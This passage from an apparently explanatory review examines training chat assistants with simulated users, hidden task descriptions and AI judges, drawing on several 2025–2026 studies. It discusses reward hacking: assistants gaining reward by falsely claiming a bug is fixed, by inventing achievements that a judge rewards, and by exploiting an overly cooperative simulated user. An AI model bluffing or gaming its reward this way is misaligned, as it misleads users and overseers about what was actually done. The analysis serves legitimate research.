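With the judge, the assistant still gains 0.04 from bluffing, down from 0.32. Even a perfect judge of whether the task is done only makes the assistant indifferent between honesty and bluffing. Yet a user who wrongly thinks that her bug is fixed may release the broken program. A formal assistance game can include that later loss in the reward, but the recipe's reward covers only the conversation. To make honesty the better choice, the developers would have to reward it separately, as in the last row, or continue the game until the false claim causes harm.

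Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the judge is as capable as the assistant. The judge has the advantage of seeing the task description, but that doesn't help it check claims about facts the description omits. Running hidden tests on code is more reliable, but the tests can miss faults.

The description also has to include what the user cares about. If it says only "a personal statement for a nursing course", a judge might give a high score to a moving statement full of invented achievements. The applicant wants the statement to be true, but the description leaves that out. Even an assistant that infers the description perfectly has this problem, because the error is in the reward.

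Finally, the assistant can exploit a simulated human that behaves unlike real people. Deng and colleagues saw this in early experiments with their model for asking clarifying questions. Their simulated user was so cooperative that it answered vague questions, such as whether there was anything to add, by revealing the next part of its goal. The model soon learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards in training but failed on tasks where it had to find out precise constraints. It had learned a convention that worked with its training partner, without needing to deceive it.

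The recipe fixes the task before the conversation starts. As long as the judge uses the original task description, the assistant gains nothing by persuading the simulated human to want something easier.

### Trying the recipe on open-ended conversations

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, followed nearly the whole recipe, though they don't present it as an assistance game. They took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. A simulated user received this summary and talked to the assistant for up to five turns. Two other language models then read the conversation and the summary, and scored the assistant from 0 to 10. The researchers used these scores to train the assistant, a 3-billion-parameter model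 that never saw the summary, by reinforcement learning.

The researchers repeated the training with four different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Three were language models instructed to play a person, and the fourth was one they had fine-tuned to imitate real WildChat users. They tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations that they had kept out of training, each with a checklist of what a good reply should do.

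| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played, after a real user's opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played, with varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

They also asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants. Participants saw a reply from each assistant at every turn and continued from the one they preferred. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user won 50.6% of these comparisons against the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the basic role-played user.

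The recipe can therefore improve an assistant for real people, but only if the simulated user is realistic. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user had its largest advantage over role-play in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding.

The experiment is only weak evidence on deception. Suh and colleagues measured preferences and checklist items, and did not test whether the assistant misled people. Their judges, with 24 and 32 billion parameters, were much larger than the assistant, but developers of the most capable models may not have a larger model to use as a judge. The researchers still warn that an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of the judge that trains it, and they used three different models as judges for WildBench. The hidden goals were also high-level summaries, such as "rewriting a text concisely", which leave out most of what a user would notice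 in a bad reply.

Other recent work uses parts of the same setup. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes it as a POMDP in which a prompted language model supplies the user's replies. UserRL, as briefly described in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trains assistants with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and compares different rewards for success.

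*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from a separate judge with rewards from the simulated user itself. Using the simulated user's rewards avoids the need for a separate judge model, but it makes the user's approval the goal again, so an assistant could gain by deceiving the user.

### How simulated users differ from people

A chatbot playing a user tends to be cooperative and write clear, well-organised messages. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps, withhold information and get annoyed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that prompting an assistant model is a poor way to simulate users, and introduced UserLM-8b, a model trained on what users write. Existing assistants performed worse with this more realistic simulated user.

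Suh and colleagues show what happens when an assistant trains with one simulated user and then meets another. These are the judges' scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Assistant | Talking to the role-played user | Talking to the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

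The two trained assistants seem equally good when tested only with the role-played user. They differ when tested with the fine-tuned user, and in a comparison with another of the role-trained assistants, the difference grew as the conversation went on. Even testing with the fine-tuned user makes the role-trained assistant look too good. It scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant in that test, but real people had no preference between the two.

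Using a more capable language model for role-play didn't solve the problem. A more capable model writes more fluently, but that doesn't make people easier to predict. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model that played varied personalities with a newer 32-billion-parameter one produced no significant gain. With fine-tuned users, however, increasing the size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0%.

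In the Minecraft study, too, the models that pursued the goal efficiently were poor substitutes for people, and data from real players helped. But the WildChat users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people may behave differently with an assistant that asks more questions. Suh and colleagues found that their assistant still performed well with a second simulated user, fine-tuned on later conversations with other models. They note, however, that a simulated user also has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant.

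### Learning to predict the user's reply

AssistanceZero learns to predict what the human will do next. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model assistant a similar ability. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed. Before showing the user a new draft, it predicts how the user will reply. If the predicted reply is a complaint, it revises the draft, up to three times.

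The assistant learns these predictions from a simulated user. After each conversation, the researchers also ask the simulated user how it would have replied to the drafts it never saw. As in the recipe, the simulated user has information about the task that the assistant lacks. But the reward is based on whether a maths answer is correct, how many tests a program passes, or how closely a document matches a reference text, rather than coming from a language model.

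A penalty of at most 0.01 for the number and length of messages is subtracted from this reward. The maximum penalty equals the reward a program loses by failing one more test in a hundred.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward. They also trained a version that drafts and revises in the same way but doesn't learn from the user's replies.

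| Task | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Drafts and revises, no training on replies | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 69.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| Coding | 34.0 | 48.9 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Writing | 13.7 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

Training on replies raised the score in all three tasks and reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. The coding scores have standard errors of about 3 points, so the improvement in coding score could be due to chance. The writing score measures shared sequences of words, which is a crude way to tell whether a user got the document she wanted.

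Laidlaw and colleagues expected assistants trained this way to ask clarifying questions, but in this study how often they asked depended on the task. After training, questions made up 33% of the assistant's choices in writing, 3% in coding and none in maths. This makes sense, since the maths problems were fully stated and the coding requests left out only a few details. The assistant can also learn what the user wants by showing a draft. When the researchers changed the training to keep questions frequent, scores fell in all three tasks.

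Zeng and colleagues tested only with a simulated user and say a study with people is the most important next step. An assistant that learns to predict a language model's complaints may miss complaints that only a person would make.

### Earlier methods that use part of the recipe

STaR-GATE, a method from 2024, trains a language model to ask about the hidden preferences of a role-played user. A model that knows the preferences writes a good response, and the method rewards questions whose answers make that response more likely. The method therefore has a hidden goal, a simulated human and a reward based on the goal. But it focuses on asking better questions and doesn't teach the assistant when to stop asking and act.

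In the same year, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi addressed the central choice between asking and answering, but only in short exchanges about ambiguous questions. They observed that raters who see only the next message tend to prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. Their method instead simulates the following turns and rates a message by how well the eventual answer serves users who meant different things.

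CollabLLM, from 2025, extends the idea to longer collaborations on documents, code and maths. Zeng and colleagues describe it as using simulated conversations and rewards based on effects several turns ahead to teach the assistant to uncover what the user intends. The simulated users are role-played, an approach Suh and colleagues found of little use in their own experiment. CollabLLM did have positive results with real people, so role-play doesn't always fail. The two studies trained different assistants with different rewards, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

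Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a hidden goal and a simulated user without any training, since REVOIR makes its calculations during the conversation.

### Helping without working out the goal

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the hidden goal. Its coding assistant, Empower, tries to write only what the programmer would obviously write next and leaves the decisions to her. In the pie example, it would make the crust and stop before the filling.

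The method is based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's next action influences what happens later. Ellis and colleagues use the inequality

I(next; future) = H(next) − H(next | future) ≤ H(next).

The left side is the information that the person's next piece of text gives about the future, and H(next) measures how unpredictable that text is. If the text is easy to predict, writing it gives her little influence, so the assistant may as well write it for her.

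To create training examples, the researchers cut a program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of each following piece of text. They keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.44. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop.

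Eighteen people tried Empower and an untrained model whose suggestions had a maximum length. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more, a statistically significant preference. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but this result was not significant. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model. People accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and they deleted less of what they accepted from Empower.

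Unlike the recipe, this approach needs no task descriptions, judge or simulated user in training, and because the assistant doesn't try to earn approval, it has no reason to seek it by deception. But it can't ask about the filling or help with a decision that the user would like to delegate. The inequality also implies only that predictable text gives the user little influence, not that unpredictable text gives her much. For example, Empower would leave the wording of a comment to her if it was hard to guess, even if it made no difference to the program.

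The tests covered only competitive programming problems, where much of the code is routine. The programs in the training data were also written by a language model, so the assistant learned what is obvious to that model. The user study is some evidence that people find the same things obvious.

### Do capable models need the game?

A sceptic could argue that language models will learn to help without assistance games, because their training data contains a great deal about what people want and better models make better guesses. Some results from earlier sections support this. In the tests by Filbry and colleagues, newer reasoning models did about as well in a guessing game without a separate record of beliefs as with one. In the tests of REVOIR, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did better by answering immediately than by asking.

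The usual reply is that understanding a complete request is different from handling an incomplete one. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 paper by Philippe Laban and colleagues, found that models do worse when users reveal what they want over several turns than when they state it all at once. Zeng and colleagues summarise the main cause as premature assumptions, with models attempting a solution too early, relying on it too much, and failing to take in what the user says later. An assistant in an assistance game would have less reason to do this, since it loses reward whenever an early guess leads to a worse final result.

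More recent models still have related problems, as earlier sections described. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse in the shopping benchmark by Saracay and colleagues when it had to learn the user's preferences in conversation, and GPT-6 Astra often chose outdated preferences in HorizonBench. Telling models to ask doesn't reliably help. In the study by Tao and colleagues, a reminder to ask made Gemini more accurate but not Claude.

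These failures need fixing, but they don't show that the assistance game is the best fix. The assistants trained in the experiments above had at most 14 billion parameters. A much more capable model might gain less from such training because it already guesses well, or more because it could make better use of what it learns. A direct test would be to train one copy of a leading model with ordinary RLHF and another with the same amount of training by the recipe, then compare the two with real users.

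The AI researcher Lawrence Chan raises a more practical doubt in his 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. The paper he reviews studied an assistance game in which the human doesn't yet know what she likes. At each step she suggests an option, the robot chooses one, and she finds out how good it was. Suppose Alice has enjoyed a few cherry pies and keeps asking for them. If the robot always bakes what she asks for most, she may never discover that she prefers blueberry. If it sometimes bakes another pie, less and less often but without ever stopping, she can eventually settle on her favourite.

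Chan still thinks the central idea is right. People often learn their preferences by experience, and an assistant that ignores this can prevent them from learning. But he thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and says it is not at all obvious how to build the idea into a practical algorithm. He thinks the paper would have been much stronger with a simple application to data from real people. The recipe for chat has not solved this problem, because each simulated user starts with a complete description of her task, so the assistant is never trained with a user who changes her mind, as Alice might after tasting the pie.
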